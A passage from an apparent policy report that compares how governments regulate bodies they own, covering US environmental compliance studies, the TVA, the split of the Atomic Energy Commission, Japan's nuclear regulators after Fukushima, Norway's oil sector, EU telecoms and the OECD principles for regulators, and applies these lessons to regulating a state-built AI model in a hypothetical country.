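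Regulators fined public air violators less often than private ones, though they were almost exactly as likely to respond in some way, such as with a warning or an order. Courts also seem to penalise public violators less. Konisky and Teodoro cite a 1999 study by Evan Ringquist and Craig Emmert, which found that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. This need not be favouritism, since an order to fix a city hospital's boiler may be more sensible than a fine that the public ends up paying.

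### Weak points in the evidence

The gap in formal action against water utilities has a p-value of .18, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five or six if regulators treated both groups alike. Konisky and Teodoro still count it as support for their theory, because their data cover almost every utility of that size and so have no sampling error. But violations and penalties also vary by chance from year to year, and a p-value of .18 is too high to rule out chance with confidence.

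When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air study to every type of facility that must report to the federal government, public bodies still had slightly more violations, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. That may be right, since comparing a town incinerator with a private aluminium smelter reveals little about the effect of ownership. But the finding for power plants and hospitals remains unconfirmed for other facilities under the same law.

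These facilities were not randomly assigned to public or private owners. Governments often run the hospital or water system that no company wants, and Konisky and Teodoro mention that public agencies may be "providers of last resort". County statistics capture some but probably not all of this difficulty, so part of the gap may reflect harder jobs and older equipment.

The records could also hide leniency, because they include only violations that someone found and recorded. A federal audit in 2011 concluded that states were under-reporting drinking-water violations. If officials overlook public violators more often than private ones, the true gap is wider than the measured one. Konisky and Teodoro got similar results from simplified air models that allow for undetected violations, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

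The study also includes few cases of a government regulating itself in the strict sense. The EPA sets the standards, and state agencies do much of the inspecting and punishing. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local governments and only 15 to the federal government, so the typical case is a state official inspecting a city's plant. Public bodies at most levels of government broke the rules more often than companies did. Konisky and Teodoro found mixed results when they compared punishment at each level, probably because the groups were so small.

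In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned that privatising public utilities can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He did not want the study read as a simple argument for selling them, and suggested stronger incentives and more help for public bodies as alternatives.

### Why studies of drinking water disagree

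Other researchers have used the same federal records of drinking-water violations and reached different answers. Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, covered every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership made little difference overall. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, found that public systems did worse on health and better on paperwork. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* examined 52,011 systems over the same four years that Konisky and Teodoro studied and found that private systems did worse on both.

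| Study | Systems | Who had more health or contaminant violations? | Who had more monitoring and reporting violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten and Kosec | All community systems, 1997 to 2003 | Public among smaller systems, private among the largest | Private among smaller systems, public among the largest |
| Konisky and Teodoro | Systems serving 10,000 or more, 2010 to 2013 | Public | Public |
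| *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* | 52,011 systems, 2010 to 2013 | Private | Private, by a wider margin |
| Fu and colleagues | Public and private systems in the federal database | Public | Private |

System size probably explains much of the disagreement. According to Davies and Probst, private owners held about half of all community water systems in the late 1990s but served only 14% of the population. Many of their systems supply a village or a mobile home park and may have no full-time employee to take samples and file reports. A study of all systems therefore compares many tiny private operators with larger public ones. Konisky and Teodoro left out the tiny systems and had only 480 private utilities in their sample. They describe Wallsten and Kosec's results as broadly consistent with their own. That seems right for monitoring in large systems, but not for contaminants,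 where Wallsten and Kosec found that the largest private systems did worse.

FMLink's *Is your facility's drinking water safe?* reports a 2018 study of 17,900 water systems, using records back to 1982, that found private ownership was "significantly associated with higher compliance". The article relies on the trade association of private water companies, whose chief executive cited the lead crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example of government failure. The study may well be sound, but the association had no reason to publicise the studies that found the opposite.

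Wallsten and Kosec did find fewer violations of both kinds in counties where many utilities shared the customers than in counties where one or two served nearly everyone. Households can't switch water supplier, but utilities must send their customers a yearly report listing any health violations, and the EPA publishes each system's records. Wallsten and Kosec call this benchmark competition and suspect that customers and regulators put pressure on a utility when they can see that its neighbours do better. The finding is a correlation, and such counties may differ in other ways, but it suggests that comparison between utilities might substitute for market competition.

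### Rivers, waste sites and federal agencies

Davies and Probst compared public and private records under other environmental laws, using figures mostly from 1998. The results vary widely. Under the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities may discharge into rivers and lakes, 34% of large local government facilities were in serious breach at some point in the year, compared with 29% of large private ones. Among small facilities the figures were 26% and 11%. But most of the local government facilities were sewage works, which have few private equivalents, so the comparison is partly between sewage works and factories.

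Ownership made little difference at sites that treat or store hazardous waste. Government-owned sites were about 13% of the total and 12% of the serious violators, and they received 14% of the inspections. Regulators were no more likely to take action against a private site than a public one.

The federal government did worst at cleaning up its own pollution. On the national list of the most contaminated sites, contractors had finished the main construction work at 47% of the private sites and only 10% of the federal ones. The federal sites include former nuclear weapons plants, which are exceptionally hard to clean, and Davies and Probst do not claim to know how much of the delay that explains. One EPA official told them that ten or fifteen years earlier, the Departments of Defense and Energy had "routinely refused to recognize" that the hazardous waste law applied to them. The official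 thought this was mostly over by 2001. Tables of violations don't include disputes over whether the law applies.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The most studied example of one federal agency regulating another involves the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The TVA resisted applying the Endangered Species Act to protect a small fish, the snail darter, at its Tellico Dam until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978. Congress later exempted the dam from the law.

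The Tennessee Valley Authority's dispute over air pollution lasted longer and affected more people. In the early 1970s, TVA wanted to meet the limits on sulphur dioxide largely by building tall chimneys, which spread the gas over a wider area without removing it. Federal installations, including TVA's plants, also operated without the state pollution permits that private plants needed, and in 1976 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not require federal installations to get them. Congress changed the law the following year. States and citizens' groups then sued TVA, and at the end of 1978 it agreed to install pollution controls. By then, President Carter had appointed a new chairman who favoured a settlement.

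The political scientist Robert Durant told this story in his 1985 book *When Government Regulates Itself*. According to Konisky and Teodoro, he showed that TVA resisted both the clean air and the clean water laws, much as Wilson and Rachal had predicted, but he was still optimistic that a government can regulate itself. The case supports both the prediction and the optimism. TVA delayed for years with arguments that no private utility could have used. It gave way after Congress, outside litigants and a new president had all acted, so the EPA did not force the change alone. Durant also warned against generalising from a single case and asked for comparisons with private companies, which nobody made on a large scale for two decades.

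TVA still polluted more than its size would suggest long after the settlement. In 1997 it produced 4.3% of the country's electricity, but among the power plants in the federal acid rain programme, whose emissions Davies and Probst list, it produced 6.8% of the sulphur dioxide and 8.5% of the nitrogen oxides. Davies and Probst consider its emissions roughly proportional to its output because it also produced 4.3% of the country's sulphur dioxide, but the national total includes pollution from factories and vehicles. TVA burned a great deal of coal, which would explain some of its extra pollution, and the figures don't show that it was breaking any rule by then.

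### Evidence from outside the United States

Robert Paehlke's 1991 comparison of environmental regulation in Canada and the United States largely confirmed Durant's findings, according to Konisky and Teodoro. The best statistical evidence from elsewhere concerns telephone companies. *Regulation and state ownership* explains that many European countries opened their telephone networks to competition faster than they sold the old state monopolies. New regulators therefore had to supervise companies that their own governments partly or wholly owned, alongside private rivals.

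The most important decision these telecom regulators made was setting the interconnection rate, the price a new company pays to connect its customers' calls to the old monopoly's network. A high rate protects the old monopoly from competitors. In a 2006 paper, the economists Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman compared these rates in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. Rates were higher where the state owned more of the old monopoly, which suggests that governments influenced regulation in favour of companies in which they held large stakes. This effect was weaker where the regulator had more institutional protection from the government.

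Edwards and Waverman's result suggests that institutional protection can change decisions, at least about prices, although Gilardi and Maggetti's findings might suggest that statutes matter little. The Edwards and Waverman study covers only 15 countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of an independent regulator from that of the government that created it. A government that did not want to favour its own company would find it easy to set up an independent regulator, and would have had lower rates even without one.

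A 2007 scorecard of 19 European countries is consistent with this. Comms Business' *Telecoms watchdogs lack powers to fight monopolies* reports that state ownership seemed "particularly influential" in how effective telecoms regulation was. The trade association of the old monopolies' competitors commissioned the scorecard, so it probably rated regulation as effective when it was tough on the old monopolies.

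Wallsten and Kosec also review studies of water companies in other countries, but most of these studies measure efficiency or health, not compliance. In Argentina, child mortality fell by 8% in regions that privatised their water systems, and it fell most in the poorest areas. Studies of British water privatisation reach conflicting conclusions about whether it helped.

### When the owner changes

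Comparing the same facility before and after a sale removes many of the differences between facilities that complicate the other studies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used this method on American nuclear reactors. About half of them passed from utilities with state-regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity in a competitive market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in several safety measures at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors also generated more electricity.

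This is weaker evidence about state ownership than it may seem. Most of the sellers, though called "public utilities", already had private shareholders, so the sales mainly changed how the owner earned its money. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that shuts down after an incident has no electricity to sell, while a utility with regulated prices may be able to recover some of the loss from its customers. Profit made these owners more careful because a safety failure also reduced their income. It would not have the same effect where the harm fell on other people and the income continued.

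### What carries over to AI

Most of the bodies in these studies are local utilities that a different level of government inspects, which makes them a poor comparison for a national AI model. A state inspector who fines a city's power plant doesn't work for the mayor, but the inspectors who check a national model may well work for the minister who launched it, and their whole government will have promised its success. The pressure to be lenient should therefore be stronger than it is on average in the American studies, though the data include too few federal facilities to show this.

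Violations are also harder to measure for AI than for power plants or water utilities. A power plant's sulphur dioxide emissions can be measured in tons and compared with the limit in its permit. Water utilities must send their samples to certified laboratories, which must pass regular audits, and anyone who deliberately falsifies the results can go to prison. AI has no agreed number above which a model is too dangerous, and testers disagree about how to ask the questions and how to count the failures. A lenient regulator could therefore set a generous threshold, as Orlania's director could do by recording the fault in the hospital model as minor, and the official record would show no violation. An equal number of recorded violations for public and private models would be much weaker evidence of fairness than it is for power plants.

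The closest parallel in the water data is the monitoring violation. It is a yes-or-no question whether a ministry ran the required test before launch, kept the results and reported them on time. Large public utilities did worse than private ones at this kind of duty in both Konisky and Teodoro's study and Wallsten and Kosec's. If public AI developers behave the same way, the first sign of trouble would be late or missing documents, well before anyone could prove that a model was unsafe.

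European telecoms resemble national AI more than American water does. Each country had one old monopoly, owned by the national government, and the regulator had to make a contested judgement about a fair price instead of taking a measurement. Favouritism was clearest in the telecoms evidence, and protecting the regulator reduced it. But that evidence concerns large shareholdings in companies with steady revenue, so it is less informative about a 5% stake in a developer, or about a ministry's own model, which has no revenue to protect.

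A country with one national model will never have enough cases for a statistical study of its regulator. It can still compare that model with private ones if the same people run the same tests on all of them and publish the results, as customers and regulators in Wallsten and Kosec's study could compare neighbouring utilities. The project's prestige would make this harder, because a minister who might tolerate a bad report on a town's water would be much less willing to accept a published table that ranked the national model last.

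## What happened when nuclear power and oil were given separate regulators?

Governments have faced Orlania's problem before, with nuclear reactors, oil fields and telephone networks, and many took regulation away from the body that promoted or owned the industry. This usually made regulators stricter, but the change could take years, and in the nuclear cases it came only after an accident. Governments also took back some of the regulators' independence.

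### The United States splits the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran America's nuclear weapons programme from the 1940s. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage civilian reactors and to regulate their safety. One commissioner warned the following year that "unnecessary regulation" could kill the new industry before it got started.

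The conflict became visible in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build a new type of reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his staff had not finished the safety review. The AEC granted the construction permit even though its expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues consider the popular claim that "we almost lost Detroit" false. Even so, the chairman had put himself in the same position as Orlania's minister, who announced a launch date before the tests were complete.

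The AEC also underfunded its regulators. In 1974 they made up 1,400 of its 7,439 staff and had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities together were worth $9.7 billion. The Senate Committee on Government Operations report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished". Regulation's share of the AEC's spending on civilian reactors grew from 3.8% in 1969 to 14% in 1974, but in the same years the number of plants running, planned or under construction rose from 104 to 247. Power companies were unhappy too, because the average wait for a construction permit grew from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

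The Nixon administration proposed moving the AEC's development work to a new energy agency and leaving the regulatory division unchanged except for its name. The Senate committee thought this would not complete the separation, because the regulators would still depend on the new agency's researchers or on outside contractors to find out whether reactors were safe. It gave them their own research staff and a right to the new agency's information and laboratories. Officials expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million, including $53 million for safety research. The committee also wanted commissioners from both parties, each confirmed by the Senate.

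President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

The new regulator, the NRC, kept many of the AEC's habits. Nearly all its staff and four of its first five commissioners came from the AEC. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to investigate. It found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not made safety its main concern. A serving NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". If a safety problem affected several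 plants, NRC staff could label it "generic" and then license an individual plant without solving it. In the overview chapter *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the investigators concluded that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

The NRC became much tougher after the accident. It stationed two inspectors at every plant, tightened the rules on training, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The split probably made this easier, since the agency no longer had the job of promoting reactors. But separation had not been enough to bring about these changes in the four years before the accident.

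By the 1990s plant operators were complaining of the opposite fault. In a 1994 study commissioned by several power companies, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the agency looked "both captured and capricious" to Congress. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new inspection system that relied more on measured performance and less on inspectors' impressions.

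### The reactors that Congress left out

The 1974 law gave the NRC authority over some of the development agency's demonstration reactors and waste stores, but not over the weapons programme. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* still excludes defence nuclear facilities from its work. The Department of Energy therefore both made nuclear weapons and regulated safety at the plants that made them.

In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board the year before to advise on safety at the government's weapons plants. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but the energy secretary decides whether to accept them. The separate regulator for private reactors, by contrast, can shut them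 down.

### The NRC since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the order blames the NRC for this. The NRC charges applicants by the hour. The order also accuses it of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" without weighing the harm of having less nuclear power.

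The history does not entirely support this. Construction costs began rising sharply in the 1970s, and Longstreth and colleagues report that utilities' orders for new reactors were already slowing before Three Mile Island. But the order has a reasonable point about incentives. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but not for safe plants that go unbuilt may demand too much caution. Congress had accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits.

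The order goes further and makes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" the NRC's mission. It requires the agency to rewrite its regulations, cut its staff and decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a reactor. It also sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The order restores some of the AEC's double role, although the Department of Energy still runs the programmes that develop and fund reactors.

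In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC until that January. No president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). The dismissal came a year before the Supreme Court confirmed the president's power to remove the heads of such agencies. The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025, including its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts.

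The commission returned to five members at the end of 2025. Its new chairman, Ho Nieh, worked at the NRC for more than 20 years and was also a vice president of a nuclear power company. Three of the five members have worked in the industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. That experience may help them spot an operator's excuses, but it may also make them more sympathetic to those excuses. Nieh promised in 2026 that the agency "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment", and insisted that this did not mean compromising on safety.

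In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data and analysis from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. This saves the cost of repeating good tests, and the agency promises to keep making its own judgement. But the executive order asked the NRC not to revisit risks that the two departments had already addressed, and the Department of Energy wants those reactors to succeed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that some of the data would be classified and that the rule would bypass independent review. The agency's ability to check the data depends on its remaining experts, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that "interns and fellows" would replace the people it had lost.

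The NRC is also limiting two ways for outsiders to challenge it. A November rule sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another rule, due to take effect in February 2027 unless it attracts serious objections, narrows the work of the advisory committee that doubted Fermi 1 in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or be able to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change and thinks it suits the committee's task of advising on new technology.

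None of this proves that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor. The agency still has its own staff and legal powers, and commissioners from both parties. Its legal separation from the Department of Energy has hardly changed since 1975, yet the president has changed its mission, leadership and working methods in about 18 months.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and other parts of the ministry. A second body in the Cabinet Office, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work, but it had few powers.

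On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the private company TEPCO, and three reactors melted down. Several inquiries followed. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four of them, each organiser expected the others to produce biased results. The parliamentary commission had the best claim to independence from the cabinet. Its own report (NAIIC, 2012) notes that it was the first independent commission the Diet, Japan's parliament, had ever chartered. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed workers and displaced residents.

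The commission called the accident "clearly 'man-made'", as translated in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). It found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant, and that NISA had not made the company prepare for one. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. TEPCO knew far more about its reactors than NISA did, and the ministry above NISA wanted those reactors to keep running. The inquiry could not measure how much each factor mattered, but together they left NISA with little reason to insist on expensive repairs.

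In September 2012, the Diet replaced both safety bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the Diet's consent. Most of the first staff came from NISA, so the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions during the first five years. This rule addressed a problem that the Americans had largely left alone in 1974.

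The new authority soon had to regulate a company that its own government controlled. In July 2012 the Japanese state had rescued TEPCO by buying just over half of its voting shares for a trillion yen, and it needed the company to earn money to pay for the Fukushima accident. Restarting TEPCO's huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant was the obvious way to do that. In April 2021 the authority prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there because the company had failed to protect the site against intruders. The ban made a restart impossible until the authority lifted it in December 2023. This is strong evidence that separation can work even when the state owns the regulated company, although public anger about the accident would have made leniency towards TEPCO politically dangerous.

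The authority has since lost some of its power. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on how long a reactor can operate from the authority's own law to one that the economy ministry administers, so that reactors could run for longer. The authority's members accepted the change by four votes to one. The authority kept the power to inspect ageing reactors, and in 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first time it had blocked a restart.

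### What the International Atomic Energy Agency requires

In general safety requirements first published in this form in 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, asks governments to make their regulators "effectively independent" in safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence them. The government must also give the regulator enough money, staff and legal authority, and keep political pressure out of its decisions. If a government department runs a nuclear facility, the regulator must be independent of that department too.

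These standards do not bind most countries, but the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety binds the countries that join it. It requires "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It covers only civilian power plants, so it would not have helped at Rocky Flats.

Japan had joined the convention before it put NISA inside the economy ministry. An IAEA team that reviewed Japan's arrangements in 2007 judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Four years later the Fukushima accident showed that this judgement was wrong. The reviewers could examine the organisation charts and legal powers and interview officials, but visitors can much less easily tell when an inspector has chosen not to ask a question.

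### Norway and its oil company

Norway separated the state's roles in oil before anything had gone wrong. In 1972, soon after the discovery of a large oil field in the North Sea, parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a technical regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate. A ministry made policy and awarded licences, Statoil looked for oil, and the Directorate advised the ministry and supervised Statoil along with its foreign competitors.

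Admirers of this arrangement often overlook that for decades Norway's oil ministry both oversaw the Directorate and managed the state's ownership of Statoil. The Directorate and Statoil were therefore separate bodies under one minister, as the British government's AI testers and AI fund are now.

Other parts of Norwegian politics made up for this. When Statoil's income grew so large that politicians worried about the company's power, parliament agreed to transfer much of that income directly to the state from 1985. A few years later, the chief executive lost his job over huge cost overruns at the Mongstad refinery. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad, argues that Norway's success depended on much more than a formula for dividing functions. A summary by PESD, the Stanford University energy programme that published the study, calls the real story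 "messy and political".

In 2004 Norway made a further separation, moving responsibility for safety from the Directorate to a new agency under the labour ministry. The Directorate had been responsible both for getting the most from the oil fields and for protecting the workers on them. The United States made a similar change after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010. A single agency had leased federal waters to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and inspected their rigs. The government split it into three.

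### The ten-country comparison

Development organisations began to recommend Norway's arrangement to other oil producers. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011), a Stanford study, tested this advice by comparing ten countries that ran their oil sectors in very different ways. It concluded that a country could develop its oil successfully without separating the functions, and that separation had worked only where two conditions were present.

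One condition is institutional capacity, meaning enough skilled and reliable officials to do the work. A regulator can check an oil company only if it has engineers who understand the company's data. A country with 30 such engineers may do worse by dividing them among three bodies than by keeping them together. The other condition is political competition. Where parties regularly alternate in power, the opposition gains by exposing a regulator that favours the state company, and the government knows that its rivals may soon control both the regulator and the company.

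| | Strong political competition | Unchallenged leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Separation can work, as in Norway | One body can often do both jobs adequately, but a change of leader may upset this |
| **Low capacity** | The hardest case, as in Nigeria: nobody can control the whole sector, and separation is difficult to carry out | Keeping the functions together may work better until capacity grows |

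Angola's state oil company, Sonangol, ran the country's oil business and also awarded and supervised foreign companies' licences. Those companies generally found it competent, but the arrangement was risky because it depended on President José Eduardo dos Santos, who ruled for 38 years. After he left office in 2017, his successor moved the licensing powers to a new agency.

Ten case studies cannot show what would have happened if each country had chosen differently. Governments with capable officials and real elections may be the most willing to accept a separate regulator, so some of the apparent benefit of separation may come from those traits. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version covering eight countries, explicitly excludes the effects of combined control on human welfare.

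The study measured how well countries developed their oil, so it doesn't show whether separate regulators made the industry safer. A state company that regulates itself can produce plenty of oil while polluting a river or neglecting its workers. The AEC would also have looked successful by a similar standard, since the United States built many reactors under it. The study's finding about capacity is more useful for AI. In Orlania, an inspectorate created quickly outside the digital ministry might have been independent but unable to test anything.

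Modern Diplomacy blames the decline of Venezuela's PDVSA and the troubles of Mexico's Pemex on states that both owned and regulated their oil companies. Political interference clearly damaged both companies, but the ten-country comparison suggests that the lack of a separate regulator was not the whole explanation. Mexico did create a separate oil regulator in 2008, but in 2025 it abolished that body and gave its powers to the energy ministry, whose head also chairs Pemex's board.

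This ministry-led arrangement is common. Heller and Marcel, in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, distinguish it from the Norwegian model and systems where the national oil company dominates regulation. The American Commerce Department's dual role as shareholder and regulator resembles the ministry-led model.

### The European rule for telephone companies

Until the 1980s most European governments ran the national telephone network through a ministry or a state monopoly, which often also decided whose equipment customers could connect to it. A company that wanted to sell telephones therefore needed the approval of its main competitor. In 1988 the European Commission ordered member states to have an independent body approve equipment, and in 1990 it extended the requirement for independence to the regulation of telephone services.

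Since 2002, EU law has required any member state that owns or controls a telecoms operator to ensure "effective structural separation" between regulation and the activities connected with ownership. A government can comply without selling its company, by keeping its shares in the finance ministry and its regulator elsewhere. Reforms in 2009 also barred governments from instructing regulators on how to supervise the market and from dismissing their heads early without proper grounds, and required governments to give regulators separate budgets.

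Separating the regulator from the owner within one country can still fail when the legislature takes the company's side. In 2007 Germany owned nearly a third of Deutsche Telekom, directly and through a state bank. The German parliament passed a law that largely exempted new markets from regulation, just as the company was building a fast broadband network that competitors wanted to use. The government defended the law as an incentive to invest, a reasonable argument that a government with no shares could also make. The European Commission took Germany to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2009 that the law unlawfully restricted the regulator's discretion.

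The German regulator could not have overruled its own parliament, but the Commission and the Court could, because Germany had bound itself to EU law and neither body answered to the German government. This outside enforcement, as well as the regulators' own statutes, may therefore help explain why Edwards and Waverman found that well-protected regulators favoured state-owned companies less.

### Body, minister, money or staff?

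These cases separated different things, which makes it possible to compare what each kind of separation achieved.

| Regulator | Separate body? | Who controls its leaders? | Where its money comes from | Where its first staff came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, Japan, until 2012 | Only within the economy ministry | The economy minister | The economy ministry | Largely the same ministry |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan | Yes | The prime minister appoints them for fixed terms, with the Diet's consent | State budget, through the environment ministry | Mostly NISA, with limits on returning |
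| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, United States | Yes | The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and has dismissed one | Congress, which recovers most of it from fees | Mostly the AEC |
| Norwegian Petroleum Directorate | Yes | The oil ministry, which also managed the state's shares in Statoil for decades | State budget | Its own recruits |
| EU telecoms regulators | Yes | National governments, within limits in EU law | Separate budgets, by law since the 2009 reforms | Varies by country |

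Creating a separate body did little by itself. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had its own staff and inspectors but still worked for a minister who wanted reactors to run. The most important change in Japan seems to have been taking the regulator away from that minister, who could then no longer quietly discourage strict decisions. Norway managed for decades without this step, but its parliament was willing to confront the state oil company, and a government that relies on such a parliament has no guarantee that it will stay willing.

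Separating staff is slower and harder. In both nuclear cases, the new regulator needed people who understood reactors, and nearly all of them worked for the old one. Excluding them would have left the new regulator without the expertise it needed. Japan restricted staff from returning to the old ministry, a sensible compromise that let the new authority keep the experts while reducing their reason to please former colleagues. An AI regulator would face a similar shortage, but many of its experts would come from the companies it regulates and could easily return to them.

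Funding can undo the other kinds of separation even if the law that created the regulator stays the same. The 2025 executive order requires the NRC to enforce its 18-month deadline by capping the total hourly fees it can collect from each applicant. Suppose the cap covers 10,000 hours of review, and after 9,500 hours an engineer finds a possible flaw that would take another 2,000 hours to investigate. The agency can charge for only 500 of those hours and must pay for the other 1,500 some other way. Without a cap, hourly fees reward the agency for working slowly. Longstreth and colleagues would reduce or abolish the application fees and have Congress fund the agency directly. This would remove the incentives to rush and to delay, but leave the regulator more dependent on the politicians who set its budget each year.

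## What do the OECD's standards ask of a state that is both owner and regulator?

Three sets of OECD standards are relevant to a government in Orlania's position: the 2014 principles for regulators, the 2021 recommendation on fair competition between public and private companies, and the guidelines for state-owned enterprises, first issued in 2005 and last revised in 2024. The OECD developed much of this work with electricity, telephones and railways in mind. A government that owned most of an AI company would have to do a lot to meet the standards. They cover a ministry's own model only in part, and the strictest of them would not apply to a passive 5% stake.

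### Seven principles for regulators

In 2012 the OECD's governing council recommended that countries set a consistent policy for their regulators, so that people could trust them to decide "without conflict of interest, bias or improper influence". In 2014 the OECD published *The governance of regulators*, a guide to writing such a policy. OECD staff use its seven principles as criteria when they review a country's regulatory system. Orlania's AI inspectors, who work inside the ministry that trains the national model, would do badly on all seven.

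| Principle | What it means | What a reviewer would find in Orlania |
|---|---|---|
| Role clarity | The regulator has clear aims that do not conflict | One ministry trains the model, drafts the standards and inspects |
| Preventing undue influence | Neither government nor industry can improperly steer decisions | The inspectors' minister has announced the launch date |
| Decision-making structure | The law settles who decides: one person, a commission, or a board with a chief executive | One director decides, and the minister is the director's superior |
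| Accountability and transparency | The regulator explains its decisions and others can challenge them | The director can record a serious fault as minor, and nobody outside sees the record |
| Engagement | The regulator hears from everyone its decisions affect | Hospitals and patients have no part in the decision |
| Funding | The regulator has enough money, from a source that does not distort its work | The ministry pays for both the launch and the inspections |
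| Performance evaluation | The regulator measures whether it is achieving its aims | The only target anyone checks is the launch date |

Role clarity is the hardest of these for a state that builds AI to meet. The 2014 guide allows a government to give one regulator conflicting functions only if this brings a clear public benefit and the government can manage the conflict. Orlania might meet the first condition, because it has few AI experts and benefits from keeping them together, but it does not meet the second, because everyone who could manage the conflict works for the minister who has the conflicting roles.

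The OECD also describes three cases in which independence matters most. The first is a regulator whose decisions people will trust only if it keeps its distance from politicians and industry. The second is a regulator that applies the same framework to government and private bodies. The third is a regulator whose decisions can greatly affect particular interests, which then have a reason to pressure it. An AI regulator covering both a ministry's model and a private company's would fit the second case, and one that could delay a frontier model would fit the third.

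The second condition applies only if the law covers the government's own systems. A government that exempted its models from the law would therefore have one less reason to make its regulator independent, even though its conflict of interest would be worse.

### Where pressure enters

The OECD's 2016 study surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries on how independence works in practice. Protection against open interference looked strong. All but one said ministers could not overturn their individual decisions, and 41 had board members with fixed terms and clear rules on dismissal.

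The exception was Norway's communications regulator. Between 2013 and 2015 the transport and communications ministry overturned three of its decisions on appeal, including one on a test of whether mobile companies' rivals had room to make a profit. The Norwegian state owned just over half of Telenor, the country's largest mobile company. A different ministry managed those shares, and the OECD does not record who gained from the reversals, so they are not evidence of favouritism. But a competitor that lost such an appeal could reasonably have wondered whether the state was favouring Telenor.

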